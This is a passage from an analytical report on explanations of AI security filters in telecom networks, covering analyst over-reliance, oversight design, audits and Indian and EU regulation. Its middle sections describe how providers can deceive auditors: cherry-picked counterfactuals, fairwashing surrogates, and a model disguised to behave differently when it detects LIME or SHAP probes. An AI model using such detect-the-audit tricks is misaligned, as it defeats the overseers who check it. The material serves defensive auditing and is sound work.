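This could happen with the traffic filter. Suppose it reports that a customer sent sixty gigabytes to a new destination at two in the morning. An analyst can confirm each of these facts in seconds and may feel that she has checked the alert. But the facts fit a hospital sending scans just as well as a theft, and the explanation omits who owns the destination, the one fact that would distinguish the two. Singh and Mulgund found in *How do Cybersecurity Professionals Calibrate Trust and Justification* that security professionals' attention moves from the original signal to the explanation, which makes such a gap harder to notice.

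People may also judge a model by whether its stated reasons look acceptable. In *How do I fool you?* (2019), 41 domain experts decided whether they would trust a model enough to deploy it. Their answers depended mainly on whether race and gender appeared in the explanation. Misleading explanations led them to trust a model that they considered untrustworthy once they saw how it worked.

*Beyond the Black Box* calls the evidence mixed, and Buijsman found a few studies in which explanations designed for the task helped people judge the output. But according to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), explanations that gave rules or similar examples often increased reliance on the AI even when it was wrong.

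Some designers try to prevent this by withholding the AI's recommendation until the analyst has thought about the case. *ContextBuddy* (2025) notes that delays can reduce over-reliance but may lead experienced analysts to ignore good advice. Its own design shows evidence for and against each type of attack and recommends none of them. This is sensible, but the loan experiment gives reasons for caution. Participants decided before they saw the advice, and many still gave up correct answers. One of the chats steered people towards weighing the evidence, but it did not significantly improve how they relied on the AI.

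### Explanations that staff can check

A more promising approach is to make the AI's claims quicker to check than to work out from scratch. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that two of the researchers built while working as analysts in a university's security operations centre. The agent looks up the evidence for an alert and drafts a report. At first, it described its lookup results in words. The descriptions were correct, but analysts would not rely on them, and one repeated every lookup by hand.

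The researchers then had the software attach a screenshot of each page the agent consulted. Analysts' use of the agent rose from 1.4% of tickets in its first four weeks to 47.9% in the last four. The researchers changed other things during those months, so the screenshots may not explain the whole increase. The software captured the screenshots directly from the source, so the model could not have made them up, as it could with text.

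An explanation can include a genuine screenshot and still reach a wrong conclusion. One alert mentioned known malware only as background, but the agent looked it up and reported it as if it were on the user's computer. Another time, the agent invented a suspicious web address, and the analyst found out only by asking where it had come from. Each claim in an explanation should therefore come with a link to its source and a description of how that source relates to the alert.

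The analysts reused at least part of the agent's text in 91% of 108 tickets but kept its verdict in only 67%, so they did not simply copy it. However, the published counts imply that they agreed with all 38 of its "benign" verdicts. Nobody independently rechecked the tickets, so it is impossible to tell whether the agent was right every time or the analysts had the same weakness as those in Bono's trial.

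In 26 tickets, analysts also deleted the agent's statement that it was uncertain. They often had good reason, because they had information about the network that the agent lacked. But someone who later reads only the final report will not learn of any doubt, so the operator should keep the draft with the report.

### Which alerts should carry a full explanation

Suppose four analysts on an eight-hour shift receive 1,200 alerts. If they work without breaks, they have 96 seconds for each alert. If reading an explanation adds 30 seconds per alert, they can handle only about 914 and must leave the other 286 unexamined.

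Explanations do not always take this much time. In Rajhans's experiment, the slowest style took only 4.5 seconds longer than the fastest. With that delay added to each alert, the team could handle 1,146 alerts. An explanation can save time if it replaces work the analyst would otherwise do. If it saved her 30 seconds of lookups per alert, the team could handle about 1,745. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* lists poor integration with analysts' tools among the main barriers to using explanations, and an analyst who has to open another program to read one will not save any time.

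If explanations do cost 30 seconds, the team has to find the time elsewhere. By cutting routine alerts from 96 seconds to 90, it could afford full explanations for 200 alerts a shift (200 × 126 + 1,000 × 90 = 115,200). It should spend them where an explanation could change the decision and a wrong decision would do serious harm:

- alerts on lines that serve hospitals or emergency services, and any alert where the next step would cut off a customer
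- alerts where the evidence conflicts, or where the score is only just above the threshold
- a random sample of the alerts that the AI would dismiss, which analysts should judge before they see its verdict

Repeated alerts can share an explanation. In Banstola and colleagues' study, 15 of the tickets that the agent called uncertain and analysts closed as benign came from the same pattern. On that network, the pattern usually meant that a student was running a web service from their own device. A single note about it could have covered all 15 tickets.

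If far more than 200 alerts need a full explanation, the operator needs more analysts or a filter that raises fewer alerts. Hurrying the existing staff is risky. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes an experiment with pathologists in which AI support improved overall performance, but participants depended on its advice more when they were short of time. Rastogi and colleagues cite an average of 3,832 alerts a day in security operations centres, where staff ignore 62% of them, so many analysts probably work under constant time pressure.

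### What overseers need besides an explanation

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, summarise four conditions for effective oversight from earlier work. The overseer must have the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over her own actions (she must not be exhausted, for instance) and the motivation to do the job well. An explanation mainly helps her recognise a problem. If the engineer understands that the filter has blocked a hospital by mistake but needs a manager's permission to lift the block, the explanation alone does not help the hospital. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

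The engineer on shift needs written authority to stop the AI at any hour, and a control that shuts it off without taking down the rest of the network. She should not face punishment for a stop that proves unnecessary, or she will hesitate the next time. The AI Act's article on human oversight also requires the means to intervene, but only for high-risk systems.

The engineer also needs a manageable task. Faas and colleagues asked four groups of three people to oversee an AI that graded student exams. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, less than 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to focus on borderline cases or on the AI's known weaknesses. Exam grading is very different from network operations, but an engineer who has to approve hundreds of proposals a night faces the same problem. Training should teach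 her where the AI tends to fail and let her practise on cases where its advice is wrong.

The participants also wanted to discuss cases with colleagues, which is a good reason to give the engineer someone to call at two in the morning. After the incident, she needs somewhere to report a recurring fault, because she can lift one block but cannot retrain the filter. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three layers of oversight. People in the real-time layer correct single outputs, those in the systemic layer look for patterns and change the system, and those in the compliance layer enforce legal and contractual duties. If the same block recurs night after night, the people in the systemic layer should learn of it the morning after it first occurs and have the authority to change the filter.

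How much an overseer has to do also depends on the AI's freedom to act. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) propose four modes of oversight for critical infrastructure. They write mainly about robots, but the modes fit networks too. The last column adds what the overseer would need to know in each mode.

| Mode | Proposed use | What the person needs to know |
|---|---|---|
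| Out of the loop: the AI acts within fixed limits | Routine operation, and reactions too fast for people | Afterwards, whether the AI stayed within its limits |
| On the loop: a person watches and can override | Predictive maintenance and stable operation | What has changed, and how to stop it |
| In the loop: the AI needs approval before it acts | Restoring or reconfiguring services, and other high-consequence decisions | Why the AI proposes this action, whom it affects and how to undo it |
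| In command: people set goals and limits | Crises and unexpected events | How the AI has behaved across many cases, and where it fails |

By these criteria, cutting off a hospital requires a person in the loop, and she needs enough time to check the proposal.

### Testing with planted errors

The clearest sign that explanations are not working is that staff approve wrong advice about as often as correct advice. If engineers approve 95% of correct proposals and 93% of wrong ones, their approval is almost worthless as a safeguard. Other signs may appear in ordinary logs, such as approvals that take less time than reading the proposal would, or staff who never overrule a "harmless" verdict. Rajhans recommends recording which explanations an analyst opened before acting, as evidence of due diligence. This evidence is weak, because analysts can open an explanation without reading it, and those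 who know about the log may do so just to protect themselves.

An operator usually finds out which real proposals were wrong only much later, if at all. It can get an answer sooner by planting errors, as Bono did.

1. Collect past cases whose correct answers are known. Prepare correct advice for some and wrong advice for others, including both missed attacks and false alarms.
2. Write explanations for the wrong advice in the system's usual style. Some should contain a flaw that staff could find, such as calling a destination new when the customer's records show regular transfers to it.
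3. Mix these cases into normal work. Choose at random which ones come with an explanation and which with the advice alone, a comparison that Bono's trial lacked.
4. Have the software intercept any approved test action before it reaches the network, and have a supervisor make sure that real alerts do not wait because of the test.
5. Compare how often staff approve correct and wrong advice, with and without explanations.

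Suppose that without explanations, staff approve 80% of the system's correct proposals and 40% of its wrong ones. With explanations, they approve 90% and 60%. The gap between the two rates has shrunk from 40 points to 30, so the explanations have made the advice more persuasive without making its errors easier to spot. Someone who looked only at the correct proposals would miss this and think the explanations had helped.

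The test needs around forty planted errors with explanations and forty without to have about a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference as big as Bono's (46% against 17%). It needs more if a few people make most of the decisions. The operator should tell staff that it runs such tests, though not when, and should not use the results to discipline individuals, who may otherwise start rejecting good proposals to be safe.

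If staff fail the test, the operator can redesign the explanations, give staff more time or send them fewer proposals, and then test again. Until the results improve, the operator should not let the AI carry out high-consequence actions on their approval alone. An operator that cites an engineer's approval to a regulator should also be able to report how often its engineers approve wrong proposals.

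## Checking an explanation supplied by the party under examination

An operator can plant errors to test whether explanations help its own staff. A hospital or a regulator has less control, because the explanation it receives usually comes from the operator or the vendor, and either may benefit from an explanation that makes the system look good. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) lists avoiding blame and hiding unfair treatment among the motives for manipulating explanations. Tests such as deletion are designed to catch unintentional errors, and a provider who knows which tests to expect can prepare for them.

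Suppose the operator also sells storage for medical images, and its traffic filter raises the score of any large transfer to a rival's service. When the filter blocks a hospital's scans, a true explanation would include who owns the destination. The operator would struggle to justify using that factor for network security, so it would much rather cite the transfer's size and time of day.

### Making a model look better than it is

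A provider can mislead most easily by choosing among explanations that are all technically correct. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that post-hoc explanations are useful when everyone wants the same thing, as in debugging, but work poorly when interests conflict. The provider chooses the explanation method, its settings, the background data and the model itself, and nobody can prove that one reasonable choice is the right one. On a credit dataset with 20 features, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. Their argument concerns individual decisions about people based on tabular data, but the operator of a filter that uses traffic statistics has just as much choice.

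*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) defines a cherry-picked explanation as one that does not come first under the provider's own ranking rule. Suppose the operator's rule is to report the counterfactual with the fewest changes. The hospital's scans would have gone through with one change, a different destination, or with two changes, a smaller batch and an earlier hour. Reporting the two-change counterfactual would break the rule. But an operator that announces its rule only after seeing both counterfactuals can choose a rule that puts the two-change counterfactual first, for example by counting any change of destination as a very large step.

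Hinns and colleagues found that even an auditor with full access to the explanation procedure may be unable to detect cherry-picked counterfactuals, because counterfactuals for the same decision often vary so much that the cherry-picked ones do not stand out on the usual quality measures. They recommend standard, reproducible procedures over attempts at detection. An operator should therefore deposit its method, settings, background data and ranking rule with an outside party before any dispute arises.

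A provider can also build a surrogate that looks fairer than the model it imitates. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) searched for short rule lists that agreed with an opaque model but treated two groups more equally. One opaque model predicted high incomes for men and women at rates that differed by 13 percentage points. The best rule list agreed with it on 90.8% of people but had a gap of only 5.8 points. On data about reoffending, a rule list halved the gap between racial groups but agreed with an opaque model on only 74.8% of people, so a careful auditor might have rejected it.

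The method worked even better for individual complaints. The researchers studied 2,634 rejected women and, for each one, found a rule list that also rejected her but showed no gap among similar people.

This deception depends on the recipient examining the surrogate instead of the model's decisions. Suppose the filter blocks 100 of 1,000 large transfers to rivals and 20 of 1,000 similar transfers elsewhere. A surrogate that reproduces only 40 of the 100 blocks, and all of the other 20, agrees with the filter on 97% of transfers but shrinks the gap between the two groups from eight percentage points to two. An auditor can notice this by checking separately for each group how many of the filter's blocks the surrogate reproduces. Here it misses 60% of the blocks on transfers to rivals and none of the others. Hinns and colleagues describe a similar check from earlier research, but caution that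 any imperfect surrogate will fit some groups better than others. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues found that flattering surrogates also work for people they were not built for, and they expect detection to be difficult in practice.

The most elaborate approach is to disguise the model itself, which is possible because many of the altered records that LIME and SHAP use look unlike real data. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, trained a detector to recognise them and used it to build a model with two behaviours:

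e(x) = f(x) if x looks real, and ψ(x) otherwise

Here f is the model the provider wants to hide, and ψ is a harmless one. The researchers hid models that decided purely by race or gender. LIME ranked a harmless feature as most important for every test record in two datasets and for 91% in a third. With SHAP, hiding the model removed race or gender from first place for 84% to 100% of records when the harmless model used one feature, and for about 70% when it used two.

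This worked even though Slack and colleagues assumed that regulators could query the model and run LIME or SHAP themselves. The provider did have to know which method the regulators would use, since disguises built for LIME did not work against SHAP. Models disguised against SHAP also made the same decisions as the originals on only 75% to 91% of real records. If the detector could not distinguish altered records from real ones, the explanations still revealed race. An auditor can make altered records harder to detect by using only those that follow the rules of network traffic, although a record can follow every rule and still look unusual.

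*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeated this attack and reported a test that scored the correct explanations above the manipulated ones. The result is encouraging, but the comparison used explanations with a single important feature, and providers may find ways around a test once they know about it.

### What customers can find out on their own

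Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare a remote service to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour and blames their shoes. The service makes its real decision, then builds a second model that ignores the forbidden feature but gives the same answer for this one customer, and explains that model instead. Such a model always exists. For a yes-or-no decision, half of all the models that ignore the forbidden feature give the required answer.

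The hospital can confirm that it sent sixty gigabytes at two in the morning and that the filter blocked the transfer, but not that the filter blocks all such transfers. It therefore cannot tell a false explanation from a true one by looking at it. This assumes that the hospital sees only the decision on its own transfer and cannot query the filter.

Several customers can work together to look for contradictions. If two hospitals each send sixty gigabytes to a new destination at two in the morning, and the filter blocks only the hospital that uses a rival's service, then the size, hour and new destination cannot fully explain the block. But contradictions can be rare. Le Merrer and Trédan trained neural networks on credit data and swapped features such as age and foreign status between applicants. Swapping four features at once changed 4.25% of the decisions, while swapping only the feature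 that recorded sex and marital status changed 0.27%. They calculated that, to be 99% confident of finding a contradiction, a tester would need 160 pairs of applications when swapping four features and 2,555 when swapping only that one. The provider could slow the testing by limiting how many queries each customer may send.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, are even less optimistic about pooling ordinary decisions. They studied explanations that give a simple rule for the neighbourhood of a record, as LIME does. Their definition excludes Shapley values. To check such a rule, an auditor needs other records from the same neighbourhood. If the neighbourhood covers a tenth of transfers on each of six unrelated features, only one transfer in a million falls inside it, so even 10,000 pooled records would probably not include one. Bhattacharjee and von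 Luxburg conclude that groups of users can never audit explanations this way, and that an auditor needs more access to the model.

That conclusion applies to records drawn at random. Customers who have a specific suspicion can design a much better test. A group of hospitals could send the same dummy files at the same hour, over similar lines, to the operator's own storage and to the rival's. If the filter keeps blocking only the transfers to the rival, the hospitals have good evidence against the operator without seeing the model. But they must first suspect that the destination matters, and the operator's explanation gives them no reason to.

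### Testing the deployed model directly

If an auditor can run the deployed filter, it is simpler to follow the advice of Bordt and colleagues, which is to ignore the provider's explanations and test the decisions with her own methods. She could take 1,000 recorded transfers to the rival's storage, change only the destination to a comparable service with a different owner, and count how many blocked transfers now go through. Both versions look like ordinary traffic, so it would be hard for a disguised model to detect the test.

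Bordt and colleagues go further and call the provider's explanations useless once the auditor can query the model, which seems too strong. *XAudit* (2022) found in experiments that explanations considerably reduced the average number of queries an audit needed, although the worst cases were much less promising. It left incorrect explanations to future research, so this reduction may disappear when the provider is dishonest. Even then, the explanation commits the operator to a claim that the auditor can test, and if the claim fails, the regulator learns something about the operator as well as the filter.

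The auditor also has to check that she is testing the model that runs in the network, because the operator might give her a different one that behaves properly. She can compare the fingerprint of her copy with that of the file on the live system, and check that her copy blocks the traffic that customers have recently reported as blocked. To give her this access, the operator has to provide engineers' time and a safe place to run the tests, and reveal the filter's behaviour to her. She may also need real traffic records, which can contain personal data.

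### Replaying a sample of decisions

A replay audit checks whether the operator told its customers what its own tools produced. It relies on the operator's decision records, which must also include the explanation method, its settings and any random numbers it used. The auditor picks some past decisions, runs the stored model and explanation method on them again, and compares the results with the scores and explanations on file and with what customers received.

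She does not have to replay everything. Suppose 1% of the explanations are false and replay exposes every false one she picks. The chance that one randomly chosen explanation is sound is 0.99, and the chance that 300 are all sound is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05. A random sample of 300 therefore finds at least one false explanation with a probability of about 95%. For a false share p and a sample of n, the formula is:

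P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

(By this formula, 107 pairs would have been enough where Le Merrer and Trédan calculated 160, so their figures seem cautious.)

The chance of finding a false explanation depends little on whether the operator issued 20,000 explanations or a million, but heavily on the share that are false. If 0.1% are false, the auditor has only a 26% chance of finding one in a sample of 300, and would need to sample about 3,000 to get back to 95%. If she finds none in 300, she can be fairly confident that less than 1% of the explanations are false, but she cannot conclude that all of them are true.

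An operator has little reason to lie about routine alerts, so the false explanations may all concern the few decisions that could embarrass it. If it issued 10,000 explanations in a year and lied only about its twelve blocks on hospital lines, a random sample of 300 would have about a 31% chance of including at least one of the twelve. The auditor should check every explanation of a block on a hospital line and sample the rest.

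The operator controls the list of cases from which the examiner samples, and could leave out the awkward ones. The examiner should therefore compare the list with the routers' own logs. She should also choose her sample only after the operator has handed over cryptographic fingerprints of all its records. Otherwise, the operator could correct the records it knows she will examine.

Replay may also produce a different explanation for innocent reasons, such as rounding or missing random numbers. The auditor must therefore decide in advance how large a difference counts as a failure. If she allows too large a difference, some false explanations will pass. If replay exposes only half of the false ones, the chance that a sample of 300 reveals at least one falls from 95% to 78%.

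Replay cannot expose some kinds of deception. A cherry-picked counterfactual comes out the same when replayed, and Hinns and colleagues stress that reproducing an explanation does not rule out selective disclosure. A disguised model also produces the same innocent-looking ranking every time. If the 1% of explanations that are false are all of these kinds, replay will find none of them, however large the sample. Replay is better at catching an operator that edited an explanation by hand, or used one model to block the hospital and another to explain the block.

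Replay needs little computing. Even with the slow version of LIME that respects traffic rules, 300 explanations take under nine minutes. The larger burdens are storing complete records and giving the auditor access to customers' traffic data and usually to the model.

### Proving that the explanation was computed correctly

A vendor may refuse to show its model to outsiders. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check LIME explanations without seeing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. For the traffic filter, the method would work as follows.

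1. **Commit.** Before making any decisions, the operator publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. It also commits to LIME's settings or publishes them.
2. **Choose the variations.** The operator and the customer each contribute a random number. Together, these determine which variations of the record LIME tries, so the operator cannot pick variations that suit it.
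3. **Prove.** The operator supplies the score, the explanation and a zero-knowledge proof. The proof establishes that the committed model and LIME really produced this explanation, but reveals nothing else about the weights.
4. **Verify.** The customer's computer checks the proof.

In the team's tests on neural networks with standard LIME, creating a proof took at most about a minute and a half on a server with 64 processors, and checking it took 0.12 seconds. The models were tiny, with two layers of 16 units and at most 23 input features, and most commercial filters are probably much larger. Even at the tested speed, a server making proofs one after another would need up to 30 hours for the 1,200 alerts of a busy shift, and up to seven and a half hours for a sample of 300. The method therefore suits disputed decisions and samples better than routine alerts.

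A valid proof does not show that LIME was a suitable method or that the model is good. The operator could commit to a disguised filter, run LIME on it as promised, and send the hospital an innocent-looking explanation with a valid proof. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot stop a provider from training a model to produce harmless-looking explanations.

Networks pose a further problem because the operator itself measures the hospital's traffic, and could prove that an explanation is correct for measurements that are wrong. In the paper's example, a bank customer supplies the details of her own application, so she knows what the model received. The hospital should compare the size, time and destination the operator recorded with its own logs. Someone also has to check that the committed model is the one that blocks traffic, because the commitment alone does not show which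 model the operator installed.

*ZKBoost* (2026) addresses part of the training problem with a proof that a committed XGBoost model was trained on a particular dataset by a stated procedure, without revealing the model or the data. An operator that added a disguise after training could not honestly produce this proof for the altered model. But it could still tamper with the training data or choose it badly. A filter trained only on office traffic could have a valid proof of training and still block every hospital that sends scans at night.

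### Which check to use

| Check | What a clean result supports | Main cost | What others learn | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct tests | The tested factors did not change the decisions in the cases tried | Skilled staff and a safe copy of the model | The auditor learns how the model behaves | Factors that nobody thought to test |
| Replay | The stored model and method produce the explanations that customers received | Complete records, kept for long enough | The auditor sees customers' records and usually the model | Cherry-picking and disguised models |
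| Comparison across customers | The cases compared contain no contradiction | Many customers willing to share data or run tests | Customers see one another's decisions | Most false explanations, unless customers know what to look for |
| Cryptographic proof | The committed model and method produced this explanation | Heavy computing, so far shown only for small models | The recipient learns the model's general design, but not its weights | Disguised models, unsuitable methods and false inputs |

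An auditor who has the legal right to run the model should start with direct tests, concentrating on the customers whom a wrong block would harm most. These tests can show what the filter does even if every explanation is false. She can then use replay to check whether the operator reported its explanations honestly. Proofs are worth the effort mainly when a vendor will not let even an auditor see the weights, and she should still insist on sending the model her own test records.

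Bordt and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants to leave the provider no discretion has to forbid opaque models and favour interpretable ones. If the filter were interpretable, the auditor could read for herself any rule that penalised rivals' services, but she would still have to confirm that the operator was running the rules it had shown her. If the operator uses an opaque filter and allows none of these checks, a regulator should give its explanations no more weight than any other unsupported statement a company makes about its own conduct.

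## Which bodies could oversee explanations, and what powers they need

An auditor can run a filter or replay its past decisions only if someone makes the operator give her access. Explanation oversight means that someone other than the author checks that explanations exist, are faithful and lead to action. It has no settled institutional form, but committees, certifiers, regulators, investigators and courts can each do part of it. Two schemes announced in October 2026, one by India's telecom regulator and one by the industry body TM Forum, divide the work very differently.

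### Five candidates

| Body | Independence | Access to models and records | Expertise | Confidentiality | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal committee | Weak, because its members work for the operator | Full for systems built in-house; for bought ones, whatever the contract allows | Strong on the network, mixed on models | Easy, since nothing leaves the company | Can stop a system or discipline staff |
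| Certifier | Depends on who pays it and who writes its criteria | Whatever the applicant agrees to show | Can be strong | By contract | Can refuse or withdraw a certificate |
| Sector regulator | Strong on paper, but it may rely on operators for information | Whatever the law provides | Strong on networks, often thin on models | By law | Orders and fines, if the law provides them |
| Incident investigator | Strong if separate from the regulator | Good with legal powers, poor if it needs an invitation | Assembled for the case | Can publish causes and withhold secrets | None of its own |
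| Court | Strongest | What a party asks for and the judge orders | Borrowed from expert witnesses | Can close a hearing | Damages and binding orders |

The committee can stop a bad filter before it goes live, which outsiders can rarely do. But in Bovens's terms the committee is part of the actor, so it can hold a manager to account but not the operator. A court can make the operator pay damages, but usually only after the harm has happened, and only if someone can afford to sue.

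The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, will give courts better access to evidence. A judge can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the defendant refuses. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a patient injured by a delayed scan might use it against the filter's vendor, but the hospital could not.

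Most critical ICT systems lack a permanent incident investigator. In aviation, accident investigators establish causes and leave blame to others, which gives crews and airlines a reason to be frank. METR and Redwood Research's visit to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack came close to this kind of investigation, but the researchers had to work within an agreed scope, which an investigator with legal powers could have set independently.

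### India's draft guidelines

The Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) published draft guidelines on 30 October 2026 for every licensed or authorised telecom company that uses AI in its networks or services. The draft leaves most of the work to these companies. TRAI asked for comments by 27 November and later extended the deadline to 4 December, according to TelecomTalk's *TRAI Proposes That Telcos Track Customer Reports of AI Harm* (2026).

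TRAI's draft framework would require operators to assess each new or modified system before deployment for accuracy, robustness, explainability, fairness, resilience to model drift and human oversight, according to Rediff's *TRAI Unveils Draft AI Framework For Telecom Sector* (2026). Including modified systems is important because a vendor's update can change overnight which inputs drive a model's outputs. But Khaitan & Co's *Accountability By Design* (2026), a law firm's summary, mentions no method or pass mark for explainability, so an operator could perhaps satisfy the requirement with an untested SHAP chart. TRAI could prevent this by asking for the results of deletion tests on alerts from hospital lines.

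The inventory requirement is more modest and probably more useful. Operators would have to list every AI system, including inactive and decommissioned ones, with its source, purpose and risk class, and could not use unlisted systems. An inspector can check compliance without understanding the models, by tracing a sample of automatic changes in the routers' logs back to the list. If the operator cannot match a change to a listed system, it has broken the rule, however well it explains the change. The inspector would also want the inventory to give each system's version and whether it may act without approval.

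A senior executive, the AI Governance and Safety Officer, would head a committee at each operator. Its members would come from network operations, service delivery, information technology, data management, regulatory affairs and consumer affairs, according to Financial Express. The committee would review the AI systems at least once a financial year, and the officer would have to ensure that the company corrects or shuts down faulty ones. Barik reports in The Indian Express that the draft would also require a designated officer to approve each system before use. This is probably the same officer, who would then lead the review of their own decisions. A member from outside the company, perhaps nominated by hospitals and other critical customers, would make that review more credible.

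TRAI's draft makes an operator "accountable for the outcome of all AI systems used by it", including those it bought. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Herrera-Poyatos, Del Ser and colleagues, 2025) describes accountability as a step that follows an audit. Once someone has confirmed that a system complies with the rules, liability can be established for decisions based on its output. TRAI's draft does not require an audit before an operator is held responsible, which is better for a customer harmed by a system that nobody examined.

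Before buying a system, operators would also have to check the supplier's credibility, the system's limitations and the quality of its training data. Their contracts would have to include audit and inspection rights, which could let them query the supplier's model and replay its decisions. A small operator may struggle to get these terms from a large equipment maker, but it will be easier if every operator in India has to ask for them. TRAI should make sure its own inspectors have these rights too.

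Operators would have to record and investigate incidents. The New Indian Express' *TRAI proposes AI safety panels at telecom firms* gives the examples of an AI system blocking a genuine customer's number as fraudulent or making a wrong decision that disrupts connectivity. The draft sorts incidents into four grades (critical, high, moderate and low) and requires operators to report the top two to TRAI but, as Barik notes, sets no deadline for these reports. Who grades the incidents matters at least as much, because an operator that grades its own can avoid reporting an embarrassing outage by calling it moderate. TRAI would therefore have to inspect a sample of the moderate incidents, especially those that led to complaints.

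The draft gives customers less than it gives TRAI. Operators would have to resolve reports of AI-related harm within a reasonable time, but TelecomTalk points out that the draft does not define that time or require a dedicated channel for complaints. TRAI's separate complaint rules, which it amended on 2 November, require the call centres they cover to stay open around the clock, but require human help for only 16 hours a day. If an AI system blocked a hospital at two in the morning and its scans stopped, the hospital might have to ask another AI system for the reason.

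TRAI's binding anti-spam regulations give businesses more protection. Under a September 2026 amendment, an investigation starts when AI flags five numbers linked to one sender within ten days, and the sender can contest a wrong flag, according to Khaitan & Co's *TRAI Tightens Anti-Spam Regulations* (2026). A hospital blocked by a traffic filter should have a similar right.

Khaitan & Co also notes that the draft AI guidelines set no penalties of their own, so any fine would have to come from existing powers. TRAI (2023) had proposed an independent statutory authority for AI in its recommendations on AI and big data, but the government was still reviewing them in August 2025, according to Lokmat Times' *TRAI's AI recommendations under govt review; MeitY engages academia on trustworthy AI* (2025).

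Independent scrutiny may come instead from CERT-In, the cybersecurity agency, which published guidelines for auditing AI systems on 4 November 2026. According to Legal 500's *CERT-In's AI Security Auditing Guidelines* (2026), an organisation scores each system from one to four on eight risk factors, including its autonomy, whether its actions are reversible and how well anyone can assess it. The scores place the system in one of four tiers. The guidelines call for an independent audit in all but the lowest tier. In the second tier, they call for at least one audit a year by a firm on CERT-In's approved list. Privileged access to live systems can raise the tier regardless of the score, and having safeguards does not automatically lower it.

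A filter that cuts off customers by itself would presumably fall into a high tier. The guidelines also count a system's resistance to assessment as a risk, which gives vendors a reason to make their models easier to examine. But they exclude purely rule-based automation, even though a bad rule can also cut off a hospital. It is also unclear whether the guidelines are enforceable.

### TM Forum's certification scheme

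TM Forum announced its Trustworthy AI Governance Certification with the consultancy Accenture. TelecomTV reports that the software company ServiceNow, AWS and ten founding operators support it. Telecompaper's *TM Forum to offer AI trust certification in partnership with Accenture* describes the certification as the future result of a multi-year collaboration, so operators may not be able to get certified yet.

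The scheme includes trust levels, though TelecomTV does not list them. They are probably separate from TM Forum's autonomy scale, since Guy Lupo says an operator can be at Level 4 autonomy and still not be trusted. Applicants will have to provide evidence on policy, people, process and platform controls. For the traffic filter, this might mean a written policy on which lines it may block, engineers trained to overrule it, a procedure for testing updates, and software that enforces the limits. These are worth having, but a certified operator could still give the hospital a false explanation.

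TM Forum's research suggests that the industry needs better evidence that its AI is trustworthy. TM Forum (2026) surveyed 130 decision-makers at 130 operators with IBM and found that 72% called their AI trustworthy, while 14% could show evidence. Even if everyone with evidence also called their AI trustworthy, four out of five who made that claim could not support it. The result is plausible but depends heavily on what counts as evidence, and TM Forum has an interest in finding a gap that its certificate could fill.

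Critics of such schemes worry about capture, where an overseer comes to serve the companies it is supposed to check, and there are grounds for that worry here. AWS backs the certification and also sells operators a DevOps Agent. Mauritius Telecom, an operator, co-chairs the TM Forum group that defines the criteria for a related certification on running AI models (TM Forum, 2026). TelecomTV's *Governance and assurance key to telco sovereign AI success* reports that TM Forum also encourages its members to make money from "trust and compliance", but that only 43% of operators are investing in the governance, audit and assurance capabilities this would take.

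None of this proves bad faith, and people who had never run a network would probably write worse criteria. A better safeguard is to let the industry help write the criteria, but have a regulator assign the auditor and publish how many applicants fail. Operators can also use a certifier from outside the industry. TRUSTIFAI, a joint venture of the testing company TÜV Austria, a software research centre and the University of Linz, certifies AI systems, according to its press release, *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (APA-OTS, 2026). It is less likely to favour telecom operators as a group, but if applicants pay for their own certification, it still has a reason to avoid failing them.

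### What EU authorities can demand

In the EU, several authorities can demand information about a critical ICT system that uses AI, each for a different purpose.

| Authority | Whom it oversees | What it may demand | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market surveillance authority (AI Act) | Mainly providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Incident reports, documentation and training data; source code if other tests are not enough | Orders to correct or withdraw the system; fines |
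| Cybersecurity authority (NIS2) | Telecom, cloud and data-centre operators | Incident reports, audits, inspections and evidence of security measures | Binding instructions and fines |
| Lead overseer (DORA) | ICT suppliers designated as critical to the financial sector | Documents, investigations and inspections | Daily penalties for withholding information; recommendations |
| European Commission (AI Act) | Providers of general-purpose AI models | Information, and access to evaluate a model | Fines and restrictions on the model |

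Article 73 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is ten days if someone has died and two days for a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. An operator whose network recovers after three hours could argue that the disruption was not irreversible. If the outage seriously harmed a patient's health, the provider would still have to report it within 15 days. Before telling the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation into the causes. These duties depend on high-risk status, so they may never reach the traffic filter. Providers that already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws are also exempt from most of them. (Anyone relying on these time limits should check the text as amended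 in July 2026.)

Article 74 gives the authorities full access to the documentation, training data and test data of high-risk systems. They can obtain source code only if they need it to assess whether the system complies and have exhausted other ways of testing it. The Act also allows fines of up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for giving authorities incorrect or misleading information in reply to a request. These fines come close to a penalty for false explanations, but they do not cover what an operator tells a hospital.

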